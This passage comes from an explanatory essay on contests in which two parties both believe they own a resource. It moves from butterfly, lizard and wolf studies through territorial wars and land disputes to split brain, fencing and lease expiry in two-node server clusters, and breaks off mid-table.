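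In experiments on two populations, Kemp and Wiklund ruled out the idea that residents win because they are warmer from sitting in the sun. They concluded that more aggressive males accumulate as residents, and that each win makes a male more likely to win again. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* similarly found that, among males that had never been in a contest, the more active ones were more likely to win, while age and body form had little influence.

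Kokko and colleagues noticed that the contests in Kemp and Wiklund's experiments always began immediately. They suggest that the males did not respect ownership and that owners won because stronger males had become the owners over time. If this is true of speckled woods in general, Davies's long fights can't have come from a role error, because the butterflies had no ownership rule to misapply.

Past wins are also a good alternative explanation for Gilbert's swallowtails. Both came to the last fight with a run of victories, and this alone might have made them persist. This explanation fits Davies's fights less well, because the second male had little time to win anything in the sunspot.

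There is also evidence that a territory's value affects fights between speckled woods. The drop in fight length that Wickman and Wiklund recorded also coincided with warmer days and more males. They suggest that sunspots matter less as meeting places in warm weather, so males have less to fight for. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted for longer and were much more likely to win.

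Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, measured how much holding a sunspot helps a male mate. They put two males in a cage with one large sunspot, waited until one had won it, and released a virgin female. The resident mated with the female in 82 of 127 trials and the other male in 45. A sunspot is worth fighting for, but a male that gives it up still has a reasonable chance of mating elsewhere. This may be why most contests between speckled woods are short, and it makes a very long one harder to explain by the sunspot's value alone.

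### Fights that may be courtship

All the explanations so far assume that the animals know they are competing. Takeuchi doubts this for butterflies, because they cannot force a rival to leave. If both males use the same amount of energy circling, a male could do better by ignoring its rival and staying where it is. Under Takeuchi's erroneous courtship hypothesis, males circle because they cannot be sure of each other's sex in flight. Each chases the other until the other seems too unlikely to be a receptive female. The first to give up then flees, because whatever is still following it could be a predator.

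Takeuchi, Yabuta and Takasaki (2019), in *Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail*, tested this on a hilltop in Japan. They mounted dead butterflies on a motor that made the wings flap and presented them to ten territorial males of *Papilio machaon*. The males touched fresh female specimens and then began a distinctive courtship flight. They also touched fresh male specimens but rarely courted them, and they did nothing to males that they did not also do to females. They stayed longer with fresh males than with fresh females, in two cases for more than ten minutes. Takeuchi and colleagues think the males were still trying to work out what the specimen was.

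*Papilio machaon* is a close relative of Gilbert's species, *Papilio zelicaon*. Male *P. zelicaon* lock legs and beat their wings when they compete, which makes the injuries in Gilbert's account less surprising. Takeuchi and colleagues think that males in this group lock legs to pick up chemical signs of the other's sex. If so, Gilbert's males might have hurt each other without either trying to drive the other away.

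The experiment does not show that males fail to recognise rivals, because a dead butterfly on a wire does not fight back, and a male might attack only an opponent that does. The hypothesis rests largely on a preference for the simplest account of what an animal can recognise. It also has to explain why a fight would be longer when both males have held the site. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* (Takeuchi and Muramatsu, 2026) suggests that a male that has met others at a site without being attacked may come to treat the site as safe, and so be slower to flee. Two such males would chase each other for a long time, whether or not either acted as an owner.

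Takeuchi's review reports that in one hairstreak butterfly, males that had held a territory for longer chased opponents for longer and tended to win, whatever their size or condition. An increase in the territory's value to the male over time would explain this just as well. Davies's second male is harder to explain this way, because a few moments in a sunspot would have to be enough to make the spot seem safe to him.

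The dispute extends to another butterfly, *Actinote pellenea*, whose males sometimes grapple in the air and fall to the ground. In *Territorial clashes in the Neotropical butterfly Actinote pellenea (Acraeinae)*, Benson, Peixoto and Carvalho (2015) induced both males in some pairs to behave as residents and found that physical fighting became more likely. They conclude that residency makes a male more motivated to fight. Takeuchi points out that males of this species also grab females in the air and fall with them, so grappling between males could be misdirected courtship. Takeuchi and Muramatsu suggest testing whether circling males are more likely than other males to try to mate with a dead male placed nearby, as they should be if circling is a form of courtship.

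Mistaken courtship cannot explain two-owner fights in general. Great tits, blackbirds and cichlids show no comparable confusion between rivals and mates in these experiments, and Takeuchi and Muramatsu contrast butterflies with dragonflies and damselflies, whose males attack specimens of their own sex. But mistaken courtship does weaken the evidence from butterflies, including Gilbert's and Davies's experiments.

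### Changing belief and nothing else

A decisive experiment would change what an animal believes about ownership while keeping the value of the site and the strength of both animals the same. Gilbert's alternating schedule is a good starting point. If the two males are similar in size and condition, neither should have an advantage in strength, and the site should be worth about the same to both and equally familiar to them.

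Before the final meeting, one male spends an hour in a clear cage. In half the pairs, the cage is at the site and the male watches its rival in possession. In the other half, it watches its rival for just as long somewhere else, so all the watchers learn the same amount about their opponents' strength. The rival should also have held the site first, so that it is the owner whether the convention favours the earliest occupant or the current one.

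If mistaken ownership causes long fights, males that have seen their rival in possession should give up sooner than males that have not. If the cause is value, strength or mistaken courtship, fights should be equally long in both groups. The researcher would record separately whether each male attacked, how long it persisted and which male won, as Kokko and colleagues recommend. Repeating the test at a new site with the two males' roles reversed, as Kummer did with baboons, would show whether the same male wins in either role. One weakness is that a male that has seen its rival in possession might also expect more trouble keeping the site, which would lower the site's value to it.

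If fight lengths vary as widely as the war of attrition predicts, the experiment would need about 33 pairs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a twofold difference. That is a lot for wild animals, since O'Connor and colleagues got 32 fights from 77 removals. Crickets might be easier. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* describes submissive male crickets that became more aggressive after only two minutes in an artificial shelter. The effect was strongest after 15 minutes and declined within about 15 minutes of the shelter's removal, so the males would have to take turns in the shelter quickly.

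No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of mistaken ownership separately from the value of what is being fought over. Kummer let a male baboon see that a rival had arrived first, but had no group in which neither male knew about the other. Beletsky and Orians varied how long the newcomer had held the territory, which could change both its belief about ownership and the value of the territory. The outdoor cage experiment with speckled woods gave some males a reason to value the site more, but did not test belief. Gilbert's swallowtails had equal experience of their hilltop, but there was no comparison group in which one male knew about the other before they met.

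## Can contestants find out who the owner is before the fight becomes costly?

If two animals both believe they own a site, they would lose little if one discovered its mistake soon after they met. It might learn something from the fight itself, or from a cue that shows which of them has been living there.

### What a fight can teach

Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a contest in which animals learn about each other by fighting in rounds, as two rams might by butting heads. The prize is worth 10. The loser of the first round suffers a loss of 1, and the losses in later rounds are 2, 4, 8 and 16. After each round, the loser either retreats or stays for another. The stronger animal wins each round with probability x. Both animals know x, but neither knows at the start whether it is the stronger one.

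A strategy in this game is a point of retreat. An animal whose point of retreat is the third round keeps fighting if it loses the first or second round, but leaves if it loses the third or any later round. To keep the analysis simple, Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that each animal considers only the latest round. The last column below is calculated from their payoffs and is not one of their results.

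| Chance that the stronger animal wins a round (x) | Stable point of retreat | Average combined loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | First round for 28% of animals, fourth for 72% | 9.4 |
| 0.6 | First for 14%, second for 17%, fourth for 69% | 9.8 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Third | 7 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | Second | 3 |
| 0.95 to 1 | First | 1 |

An animal that has just lost a round wins the next one with probability 2x(1 − x), which is 0.18 at x = 0.9. After losing the first round, it can expect to gain 1.8 by staying for the second, because its opponent will leave if beaten. Its expected loss is 0.82 × 2, or 1.64, so it stays. If it loses again, the expected loss from the next round doubles to 3.28, so it leaves. At x = 0.95, the second round is not worth entering.

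When x is 0.5, a defeat carries no information. If every animal fought for four rounds, each would lose 2.5 on average, so some do better by leaving after their first defeat. Together, the two animals lose nearly as much as the prize is worth, much as in a war of attrition without roles.

Parker and Rubenstein found that selection favours short contests when fighting is costly relative to the prize, when each round reveals a lot about fighting ability, and when the two animals differ greatly in that ability. Two animals that have each held a site against challengers may well be close in strength, so the last condition is often not met when two owners fight.

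Fighting shows the animals which of them is stronger, not which arrived first, so a defeat is evidence about ownership only if owners tend to be stronger. Suppose real owners win 55 per cent of rounds, and an animal that believes it is the owner starts with an even chance of being right. It would have to lose 11 more rounds than it won before its chance of being the real owner fell below 10 per cent. If owners are no stronger than intruders, fighting more rounds won't help it find out who the owner is.

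A fight can therefore end without correcting the mistake that started it. The loser has learned that it can't win at the moment, but that doesn't give it a reason to drop its claim. The red-winged blackbirds that kept challenging their replacements for weeks may be an example.

### Who gains from a clear signal of ownership

Parker and Rubenstein found that selection for better assessment is weak when the roles are nearly alike, even though mistakes lead to such wasteful fights. The earlier example of a territory worth 12 to its owner and 10 to an intruder suggests why. When both animals act as owners there, each animal loses an average of 5.5 from fighting and wins half the time.

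An intruder that fights by mistake can expect 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, only 0.5 less than if it had left at once. The owner would have kept a territory worth 12 unopposed, but now it can expect 6 − 5.5 = 0.5, so it loses 11.5, which is 23 times the intruder's loss. If the territory were instead worth 11.1 to the owner and 10.9 to the intruder, the intruder would lose just 0.05 by fighting.

This applies to contests of endurance in which only the intruder is wrong. Where fights cause serious injury, a mistaken intruder also has a lot to lose. An owner that mistakes itself for the intruder loses a lot too, because it leaves a territory that its opponent was about to concede. But in the case most relevant here, owners have the stronger reason to make ownership obvious.

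### Matching an opponent to its scent

Many mammals leave scent marks of urine, dung or gland secretion around their territories. Intruders of many species walk straight past these marks, contrary to an early theory that the marks keep them out. Gosling (1982), in *A Reassessment of the Function of Scent Marking in Territories*, proposed that an intruder remembers the smell of the marks it has passed and compares it with the smell of any opponent it later meets. If the two match, the opponent is probably the owner, and most intruders do best to leave.

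An owner is easy to identify if it smells like its territory and keeps other smells off the territory. This would explain why territorial male hartebeest, which are large African antelopes, rub dung and gland secretion on themselves and stand still while an intruder slides its nose down their necks. It would also explain why male oribi, a smaller antelope, bite the old mark off the tip of a grass stalk before they leave a new one.

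The intruder doesn't need to recognize the individual it has met. Gosling points out that recognition could even mislead it, because an animal it remembers as an owner may since have lost its territory. A match is evidence that the opponent has recently occupied the territory, which the animals cannot learn by fighting.

Among the hartebeest Gosling studied, ownership comes into doubt naturally when a territory falls vacant, usually because a predator has killed the owner. Several males compete for the territory, and the new owner marks it heavily. Neighbouring males, which normally stay out, come deep into the territory and start prolonged encounters with him. After a day or two, when marks cover the territory, the intrusions stop. The timing fits the hypothesis, although the neighbours might just need that long to find out how strong the newcomer is.

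Gosling argued that an animal able to hold a territory long enough to mark it thoroughly is usually strong, and that it has more to lose than an intruder has to gain. So an intruder that leaves after matching the owner's scent to the marks may be avoiding a dangerous opponent rather than deferring to ownership as a convention.

### Tests with mice and lizards

Gosling and Roberts (2001), in *Scent-Marking by Male Mammals*, describe an experiment in which male mice approached a resident male and fought less intensely if the floor carried the resident's marks than if it carried those of an unknown third male. But the resident could smell the floor too, so it may have behaved more like an owner on its own marks, and the other male may have responded to that behaviour.

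López and Martín (2011), in *Male Iberian rock lizards may reduce the costs of fighting*, avoided this problem by staging the encounters on neutral ground. Each of 17 males spent 15 minutes in a cage where another male's scent covered half the floor, then met an opponent of similar size in a clean cage next door. Each male had two trials a week apart, in either order, one against the male whose scent it had just explored and one against a different male.

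| | Opponent matched the scent | Opponent did not match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to first hostile interaction | 120 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Average number of aggressive interactions | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Encounters won by the male that had explored the scent | 1 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

López and Martín compared each win rate with an even chance but did not compare the two rates with each other. A paired test, which allows for the same males contributing to both rates, still gives a probability of at most 4 per cent that so large a difference would arise by chance.

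Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to changing only belief. Matching opponents were no larger than the others, had no claim to the clean cage, and could not smell their own marks in it. However, neither male had any reason to think the cage was his. The result shows that evidence of ownership can restrain a fight between strangers, but not that it can stop a fight between two males who each believe they are the owner. It is also weak evidence about dangerous fights, because only one of the 34 encounters included a bite.

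Familiarity is another possible explanation, because the male already knew the smell of a matching opponent. In earlier work by López and Martín, male wall lizards were less aggressive towards rivals they recognised by smell. Letting the male smell its opponent beforehand on something other than the ground would be a useful control. Familiarity would more easily explain the delay and the milder fights than the 16 defeats in 17 encounters.

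### Evidence from the field

Observations of wild animals are less favourable. They are also scarce, because an animal may find a mark long after another has left it. *Size matters*, a study of African wild dogs, notes that field research has focused on the animals that leave marks and that much less is known about those that find them.

*Territorial Polemics* reports that resident tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, chase wandering intruders on sight, and that the intruders flee without smelling the residents. Gosling acknowledged that hartebeest intruders also often run from an owner that is still too far away to smell. These cases show that scent matching is not the usual way to settle an intrusion in every species. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it can settle a doubtful one, because a wandering animal that has just entered a territory probably knows it is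 the intruder and has no need to check.

Müller and Manser note in *Scent-marking and intrasexual competition in a cooperative carnivore with low reproductive skew* that in a number of species the evidence does not support a role for scent marking in territorial defence.

Gosling and Roberts used game theory to work out when an intruder should compare its opponent's smell with the scent marks in the territory. Under most conditions the intruder does best to make the comparison, leaving if the smells match and escalating if they don't. An owner should stand still for inspection only if the intruder has probably come across its marks already. In a large territory with few marks this is unlikely, and the owner does better to attack at once. The intruder then has no chance to compare smells, so the animals may fight even though the territory contains marks that could have prevented it.

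### When the marks are mixed or old

Scent marks can themselves cause a role error. If a newcomer starts to mark while the owner is away, each will find some of its own marks when they meet. Gosling suggests that an animal may go by the most common smell nearby and escalate if that smell is its own.

Suppose the owner made 80 per cent of the marks and each animal judges its role from five random marks. Each would then misread its role about 6 per cent of the time, and both would act as owners in about 5 per cent of contests. If the owner made only 60 per cent of the marks, both would act as owners in 22 per cent of contests. Sampling 25 marks instead of five would reduce that to 13 per cent. But if each animal had made half the marks, both would act as owners in a quarter of contests, however many marks they sampled.

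Old marks add to the confusion because they can outlast the occupation they record. Gosling and Roberts cite studies in which klipspringer antelopes still responded to marks after seven days and hamsters after 100 days. Brown hyenas may partly solve this problem by leaving two secretions at once, one that persists and one that fades quickly, which could allow a visitor to estimate how recently the owner passed.

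Marks only show which animals have managed to stay and mark recently, so even a perfect reading of them would not settle a dispute between a first occupant and a current one. Programs, by contrast, can consult a lock or registry that names a single holder.

### False marks

An intruder that marked a territory it did not hold would benefit if other animals then mistook it for the owner and left. This would be worthwhile if marks were quick to make and the real owner was slow to remove them. Gosling argued that neither is usually true, and called the evidence used in scent matching "uniquely cheat-proof". A Thomson's gazelle needs about a week to mark its territory thoroughly, and an animal that does not control the territory rarely has that long.

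Owners also remove rivals' marks. When a male hartebeest intrudes and marks one dung pile after another, the owner follows, paws away the new dung and replaces it with its own before continuing the chase. Some intruders keep marking for days or weeks and eventually take over. Their marks are then hard to call false, since an animal that can keep its marks in place despite the owner has more or less won the territory.

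The resources needed to produce scent may also discourage cheating. Gosling and Roberts found that male mice that marked more grew more slowly. But the University of Liverpool's *Scent marks signal competitive ability* attributes the reliability of mouse marks to the effort of competing with other males for the opportunity to leave them. That competition seems the better safeguard for ownership, because a well-fed intruder could produce the scent but could not stop the owner from covering it.

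An intruder might get around both safeguards more easily by picking up a smell from the territory. Gosling suggests that owners may rub themselves with any strong smell found there, such as rotting carrion or the sap of a damaged tree. If other animals treated a match with such a smell as evidence of ownership, an intruder could acquire the smell in minutes. This would not fool the owner, but it might fool a third animal. The possibility follows from Gosling's suggestion, but no one has reported it happening.

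Ausband, Mitchell and colleagues (2013, *No trespassing*) used urine and droppings from other wolves to lay about 65 km of false boundary through the territories of three packs in Idaho in each of two summers. In 2010, the collared wolves in one pack never crossed it, and the one collared wolf in another pack went less than 700 metres beyond it. In 2011, wolves from the third pack crossed it 85 times and went as far as 6.9 km beyond it.

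Ausband and colleagues suggest that the wolves may have noticed that their supposed neighbours were absent between summers and were never seen or heard. This fits Gosling's view that marks matter mainly when an intruder meets the animal that made them. However, the apparent success in 2010 could have been chance, because the study had no untreated packs for comparison and at most three collared wolves per pack.

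The deception also took a lot of work. Two technicians needed a day to refresh 7.7 km of boundary, so maintaining all 65 km took more than eight days out of every 10 to 14. Even so, most crossings happened about a week or more after the technicians had last renewed the scent.

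## Do people and states fight harder when both believe they are the owner?

States often fight over land, even though their maps, treaties and archives should make them better than butterflies at establishing who held a place first. According to War on the Rocks, a review by Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans found that 85 per cent of fatal military conflicts between states since 1945 involved territory. The Blavatnik School of Government (2014) reports that territorial disputes account for between a quarter and three quarters of all wars, depending on the measure, and are more likely than other disputes to lead to war and to recur.

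In *Grounds for War* (2014), the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Monica Duffy Toft say that evolution helps to explain why people fight so fiercely over land of little or no material value. They argue that territorial behaviour benefited our ancestors, as it has many other species, and that people still have an inclination suited to the risks and benefits of that time.

Johnson and Toft use the Hawk–Dove game. They call territoriality a "dominant" strategy under certain conditions, but they seem to mean that it is evolutionarily stable. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, which is not true of Bourgeois.

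*Bringing "Geo" Back into Politics* (2014), a short essay on Ukraine, briefly discusses disputes in which both sides believe they are the owner. It argues that owners fight and intruders leave if fighting is very harmful, other land is hard to find and the prize is not too valuable. Fights can escalate when one of these conditions fails or when a contestant misjudges the situation, which is easy if the history of a place is open to rival interpretations. It describes eastern Ukraine as a case of "two perceived territory owners, and two hawks facing each other down".

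This claim is about whether a fight starts. Unlike the war of attrition model for animals, it does not imply that a fight between two sides who both believe they are the owner will be longer or bloodier than one between an acknowledged owner and an aggressor. The figures on territorial wars don't show that either, because they compare disputes over territory with disputes over other issues. They don't separate disputes in which both sides sincerely believe they are the owner from those in which only one does.

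The anthropologist Peter Richerson doubts that people evolved to be territorial. The Western Shoshone of the Great Basin did not defend the pine groves that supplied their main winter food, because the nut harvest varied too much from year to year. Johnson and Toft reply that they would expect this of a flexible trait, and that Hawaiian honeycreepers defend territories only when food is neither scarce nor abundant. They add that the game theory doesn't depend on evolved psychology, since people can also learn or calculate a strategy.

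### The forecasts for Ukraine

Johnson and Toft wrote their essay in 2014, shortly after Russia seized Crimea. They thought Ukraine had given way there because ethnic Russians were the owners in the theory's sense. They expected Ukraine to give way again in the east because ethnic Russians were heavily concentrated there. They thought the risk of full-scale war was highest in the west, where Ukrainians would fight and many Russians still saw large areas as part of their historic homeland.

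Neither forecast proved correct. Ukraine sent troops to the east in April 2014, and the war there killed about 14,000 people before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Since then, the longest and heaviest ground fighting has been in the east and south. The simple two-owner argument, which Johnson and Toft had set aside in favour of settlement patterns, would have given a better forecast because it implies that both sides would fight for the east.

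The ecologist Peter Turchin proposed a rival theory in a commentary on the essay, but it did no better. He argued that states all pursue power in much the same way, but that some land also has "sacred" value for them. He thought annexing eastern Ukraine would be irrational for Russia because the costs were prohibitive and the region had little sacred value. Russia declared the annexation of Donetsk and Luhansk in September 2022.

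### Which side was the resident?

The economist Radek Szulga objected on more basic grounds that, under the model, Ukraine should have fought for Crimea but did not. The model defines the owner as whoever holds the territory when the contest begins, and Ukraine held Crimea. Szulga accused Johnson and Toft of stretching the definition of ownership to make Russia the owner, since the model includes neither past control nor the population's ethnicity.

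Johnson and Toft answered that the relevant contestants are clusters of people who identify with each other, not governments. That choice is defensible, but they applied it to Crimea after the outcome was known. Ukraine was the owner in early 2014 if ownership means current control. Russia was the owner if longer control counts, since it had held Crimea for much longer before the transfer to Ukraine in 1954. The Crimean Tatars had a better claim than either if earlier peoples take priority. An analyst who can choose between these rules afterwards can explain almost any result. Biologists faced a similar problem with speckled wood butterflies, but they could repeat the removals to find out which rule the butterflies followed.

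Two sides may also fight even though one of them knows it is the intruder. Johnson and Toft stress in their reply that everyone escalates when V, the value of the prize, is greater than C, the harm from fighting. If a homeland is worth more to both sides than the harm they expect from a war, they will fight whatever they believe about ownership. This weakens the two-owner explanation in the cases that interest Johnson and Toft most.

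Scarce land can have the same effect. The political scientist Anthony Lopez, drawing on work by the biologist Alan Grafen, notes that respect for ownership may break down when winners keep a territory for a long time and new land is hard to find. Lopez thinks this describes the modern system of states remarkably well.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest after 1945*, finds that states continue to seize small territories, often choosing ones with few people and no garrison, and calls this a "calculated gamble". A government that does this may believe it owns the land, but its choice of target suggests that it is trying to avoid a fight.

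To test the two-owner explanation, a researcher would need to compare disputes in which both sides sincerely claim the land with disputes in which only one does, while accounting for the land's value and each side's strength. Gibler's *What They Fight For* offers a starting point by classifying territorial disputes between 1816 and 2001, separating those over ownership from those in which the states acknowledge who holds what. But a government can dispute ownership without believing its own claim, so this classification alone would not be enough. No published study appears to have made the comparison, and Johnson and Toft end their reply by calling for tests of these ideas with data.

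### How honest parties come to disagree

Two sincere claimants may disagree about the facts or about the rule that turns those facts into ownership. In *A cooperative–competitive perspective of ownership necessitates an understanding of ownership disagreements*, Echelbarger and Tully (2023) add that people may disagree about whether a thing can be owned at all, a dispute with no counterpart in the animal models. They also distinguish the feeling that something is one's own from legal ownership and from beliefs about who owns it. Feeling like an owner is not enough to start a conflict, because an artist may still feel that a painting is theirs after selling it without disputing the buyer's title.

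In a short commentary, Echelbarger and Tully conjecture that disagreements about ownership are more likely over intangible things, where it is harder to see who is in possession, and between parties with different cultural norms. Their main criticism is that psychologists have studied what makes people feel like owners but have paid little attention to what makes them disagree.

People in disputes over land often seem to disagree about the rule for deciding who owns it. Warnke and Martinović find in *Territorial ownership perceptions and reconciliation in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel understand ownership of the land differently. The principles of ownership that people accept help predict whether they see the land as belonging to their own group, the other group or both.

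People may also choose whichever rule suits them. The anthropologist Scott Atran and two colleagues give the example of Poland, which was glad to recover historic lands from Czechoslovakia in 1938 but objected a year later when Germany claimed historic lands in Poland.

Legal systems can make such disagreements worse. Eck (2014), in *The law of the land*, argues that communal land conflict in Africa depends heavily on whether customary and state law compete. When they compete in a country with several identity groups, people cannot tell which law will prevail, so they cannot trust the courts to settle disputes predictably. One community might have a good claim under customary law while its neighbour has a good claim under state law.

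The models of role error do not cover this kind of dispute, because they assume that one of two self-believed owners is always wrong.

### When both sides think they are defending

If two groups each regard a place as their own, each can see its own attack as defence and the other's defence as aggression. Johnson and Toft interpret Crimea this way, arguing that Russia was defending what it considered home territory. A group that sees itself as the defender may also expect the other side to back down, as a Bourgeois animal does when it believes it is the owner.

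Survey research supports the first step of this argument, that both sides often feel like owners. Social psychologist Nora Storz's dissertation *This land is ours but is it also theirs* describes Kosovo, Cyprus and Israel–Palestine as conflicts in which two groups each tend to believe the same land is rightfully theirs.

In *Collective Psychological Ownership and Reconciliation in Territorial Conflicts*, Storz, Martinovic and colleagues surveyed Serbs about Kosovo, and later repeated the study with new samples of 173 Serbs in Serbia, 129 Serbs in Kosovo, 135 Greek Cypriots and 109 Jews in Israel. People with a stronger sense that the land belonged to their group supported reconciliation less. Emotional attachment to the place was not linked to lower support.

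That contrast is useful because the animal experiments could not separate an animal's belief about ownership from the value of the site. Attachment is only a rough measure of value, but the contrast suggests that claiming ownership matters more than caring about the place. The surveys measured attitudes rather than fighting, and they cannot show which attitude causes the other.

Storz, Martinović and Rosler conducted a larger survey, of 1,268 Israeli Jews, for *Support for Conciliatory Policies in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*. Those who considered their own group superior were less supportive of compromise because they were less willing to accept that Palestinians also owned the land, not because they had a stronger sense of Jewish ownership. In Hawk–Dove, believing that you are the owner and believing that the other side is not would be the same belief, since each contest has exactly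 one owner. But people can believe that a place belongs to both groups, so a settlement may not require either to give up its claim.

Governments also have reasons to present themselves as defenders whatever they believe. International law allows force in self-defence but not for conquest, and a country that appears to be the victim attracts allies and recruits more easily. Lopez suggests that evolution may have favoured a similar bluff, in which an intruder behaves as the resident, and that self-deception would help the bluff succeed. If so, a claimant could come to believe a false claim, and might then fight as persistently as someone who had made an honest mistake. Lopez offers this as a hypothesis for future research and has no data on it.

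### Contestable land in the Amazon

Land disputes within a country are easier to study than wars because there are many more of them, all under one government. *Take what you can* (Fetzer and Marden, 2016) examines violence over land in the Brazilian Amazon. Brazilian law gives some rights to people who occupy and farm land, so a settler and a titleholder can each have a legal argument for the same plot.

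Fetzer and Marden calculated how much land was protected, for example as a nature reserve, in each of 792 municipalities in every year from 1997 to 2010. Private parties cannot gain title to protected land, so protection takes it out of contention. The protected share of the Amazon rose from 16 to 44 per cent over the period, at different times in different places. Fetzer and Marden could therefore use differences between municipalities and changes over time to estimate how contestable land affects violence.

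They estimate that secure property rights eliminate "substantively all" land-related conflict at the local level, even without any change in enforcement. The estimate probably involves some extrapolation, since more than half of the Amazon was still unprotected in 2010. In a later version of the abstract, they say only that resolving the contestability of title "could" have this effect. Total conflict across the region might also fall by less than the local figures suggest if people who would have fought over land in one municipality move to another.

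The study is good evidence that contestable land leads to violence, but not that mistaken or conflicting beliefs do. Once land is protected, nobody can win title to it, whether they are a farmer who honestly believes the plot is his or a land-grabber who knows it belongs to someone else. A more direct test would record what both claimants believe, then give one of them clear title while the land remains valuable to both.

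### Courts and bargains

Unlike butterflies, people can divide what they are fighting over or pay each other to leave. In Hawk–Dove, an even split leaves both sides better off than a fight in which both believe they are the owner. Szulga notes that rational parties should be able to reach such a settlement unless they lack information, cannot trust each other to keep the agreement, or are fighting over something that cannot be divided.

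Beliefs about ownership can get in the way of a bargain. An offer that would satisfy someone who merely wants the land may insult someone who thinks they already own it. Atran and colleagues describe a "backfire effect", in which people who hold a place sacred reject sincere offers of compromise and may become more committed to fighting for it. Toft, in *Grounds for Hope*, warns that proposals to divide territory may deepen resentment.

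A court can settle the matter without changing either side's mind if both will obey it. That is harder when one claimant is the state, as in the dispute between Israel and Bedouin communities over land in the Negev desert. Martinović describes protests there in early 2022 that left demonstrators and soldiers wounded. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both consent.

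A dispute can still be very expensive when both sides accept a court. Echelbarger and Tully cite the long legal battle between Apple and Samsung over product designs, with costs estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The battle resembled a war of attrition, except that a judge could impose a result while both companies still believed they were right.

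## What happens when two programs both hold a claim to the same resource?

Two programs can both act as the owner of a resource even when an explicit record names only one. As with butterflies, a program's "belief" that it is the owner is only an internal state, such as a stored value that marks a server as active. Engineers therefore need a stronger safeguard than a court's ruling, which settles a dispute only if both sides obey it. They can build the resource to refuse requests from anyone but its owner.

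### Split brain

Suppose a company runs its database on two servers, or nodes. Node A is the primary and handles every request. Node B is a standby that keeps a copy of the data and takes over if A fails. The nodes exchange regular messages to confirm that both are working, until the network link between them breaks.

1. Each node stops receiving messages from the other.
2. B's software concludes that A has failed and makes B the primary.
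3. A's software concludes that B has failed, which gives A no reason to stop.
4. Both nodes accept changes. A customer's new order may reach A while the same customer's new address reaches B.
5. When the link comes back, the company has two different databases, and neither is just an older copy of the other.

Engineers call this split brain. Pacemaker is a program that decides which server runs which service. Its documentation, ClusterLabs' *Fencing*, explains that the harm depends on the resource. If two servers take the same network address, traffic goes randomly to one or the other and the address becomes useless. A database may diverge or become corrupted. Red Hat's *Split-Brain occurs on two-node pacmeaker cluster while stonith is disabled* describes a real case in which each server listed the other as offline and both ran the same services.

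B's mistake is a one-sided role error, like that of an animal that assumes an absent owner's territory is vacant. Better monitoring of the link would not prevent it because, as ClusterLabs points out, a node that has lost power looks exactly like one that has lost its network connection. B could avoid some mistakes by waiting longer before taking over, but the database would then be down for longer after a real failure.

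Clusters of three or more nodes can use a majority vote. If one node of three loses contact with the others, it has only one vote and stops its services, while the other two have a majority and continue. This works without communication between the two sides because only one of them can have a majority. In a two-node cluster, neither node has a majority once they lose contact.

### Forcing a node off

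The standard safeguard is fencing, which forces an unresponsive node off before another node takes over its work. It is also called STONITH, short for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head". The cluster usually cuts the node's power through a separate device, or blocks its access to the network or shared disk. Red Hat does not support clusters that have fencing disabled, and SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* (2026) also makes fencing a condition of support.

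After fencing, only one node can act as the owner, so the data is safe even if A was healthy and B has shut down a working server.

When the link between two nodes breaks, each may try to fence the other. If both succeed, the data survives but every service stops, as SUSE's *Preventing a Fence Race in Split Brain (COROSYNC,PACEMAKER)* describes. LINBIT's *2-node Pacemaker Clusters*, a guide updated in April 2026, calls this rare. The usual remedy is to make at least one node wait before fencing the other.

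Each node can wait a random time before sending the command to cut the other's power. SUSE suggests this and says it doesn't matter which node wins, since without a majority there is no way to tell which one should. But random delays sometimes fail. Suppose both nodes notice the fault at the same moment, each waits between 0 and 20 seconds, and a node loses power two seconds after the other sends the command. If the delays differ by less than two seconds, which happens 19 per cent of the time, both nodes send the command and both lose power. Replacing the random delays with a fixed five-second delay on one node would always prevent this.

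LINBIT prefers a predictable difference and recommends giving a head start to the node running the most services. This is effectively an ownership convention that favours the current occupant. It works because both nodes apply the same rule to the same facts.

Fencing can also turn into a loop. Suppose A fences B first, and B restarts while the link is still broken. B cannot reach A, so it treats A as failed and fences it. A then restarts and does the same to B. According to LINBIT, this continues until the network recovers or an administrator steps in. By default, Pacemaker stops immediately retrying fencing after ten failed attempts, but this limit does not stop the loop because each attempt succeeds.

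The loop closely resembles the "infinite regress" that Maynard Smith expected if owners always yielded to intruders. The node that has just restarted always displaces the one holding the resource, so the two keep swapping places and the service keeps stopping.

The remedy is a setting called wait_for_all, which prevents a node that has just started from running services or fencing its partner until the two have made contact. Two-node clusters turn this on automatically, according to *votequorum.5*, the manual page for Corosync, the communication software that Pacemaker relies on. The drawback is that if both nodes go down and only one comes back, that node waits indefinitely, even if its partner never returns. An administrator can override the wait, but LINBIT warns against doing so unless the partner is certainly down and will not return with newer data.

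### Leases and paused programs

A node can also pause and then resume. Alteeve's *The 2-Node Myth* describes a server that hangs while the rest of its cluster elects a replacement. When the server recovers, nothing in its memory shows that time has passed, so it finishes whatever it was doing. A majority vote does not prevent this, because the server does not check whether it still belongs to the majority.

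The same problem affects locks, which are records that give one program exclusive use of a resource. If a program crashed while holding a permanent lock, no other program could ever use the resource. Many lock services therefore grant a lease, which expires unless the holder renews it. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, shows how a lease can fail when its holder pauses, for example while the system clears unused data from memory. With a 30-second lease, the sequence might be:

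| Time | Program A | Lock service | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | Gets the lease and reads a file | Records A as the owner | Waits |
| 5 seconds | Pauses just before saving its changes | Still records A | Waits |
| 30 seconds | Paused | A's lease expires | Waits |
| 31 seconds | Paused | Records B as the owner | Gets the lease and reads the file |
| 35 seconds | Paused | Still records B | Saves its own changes |
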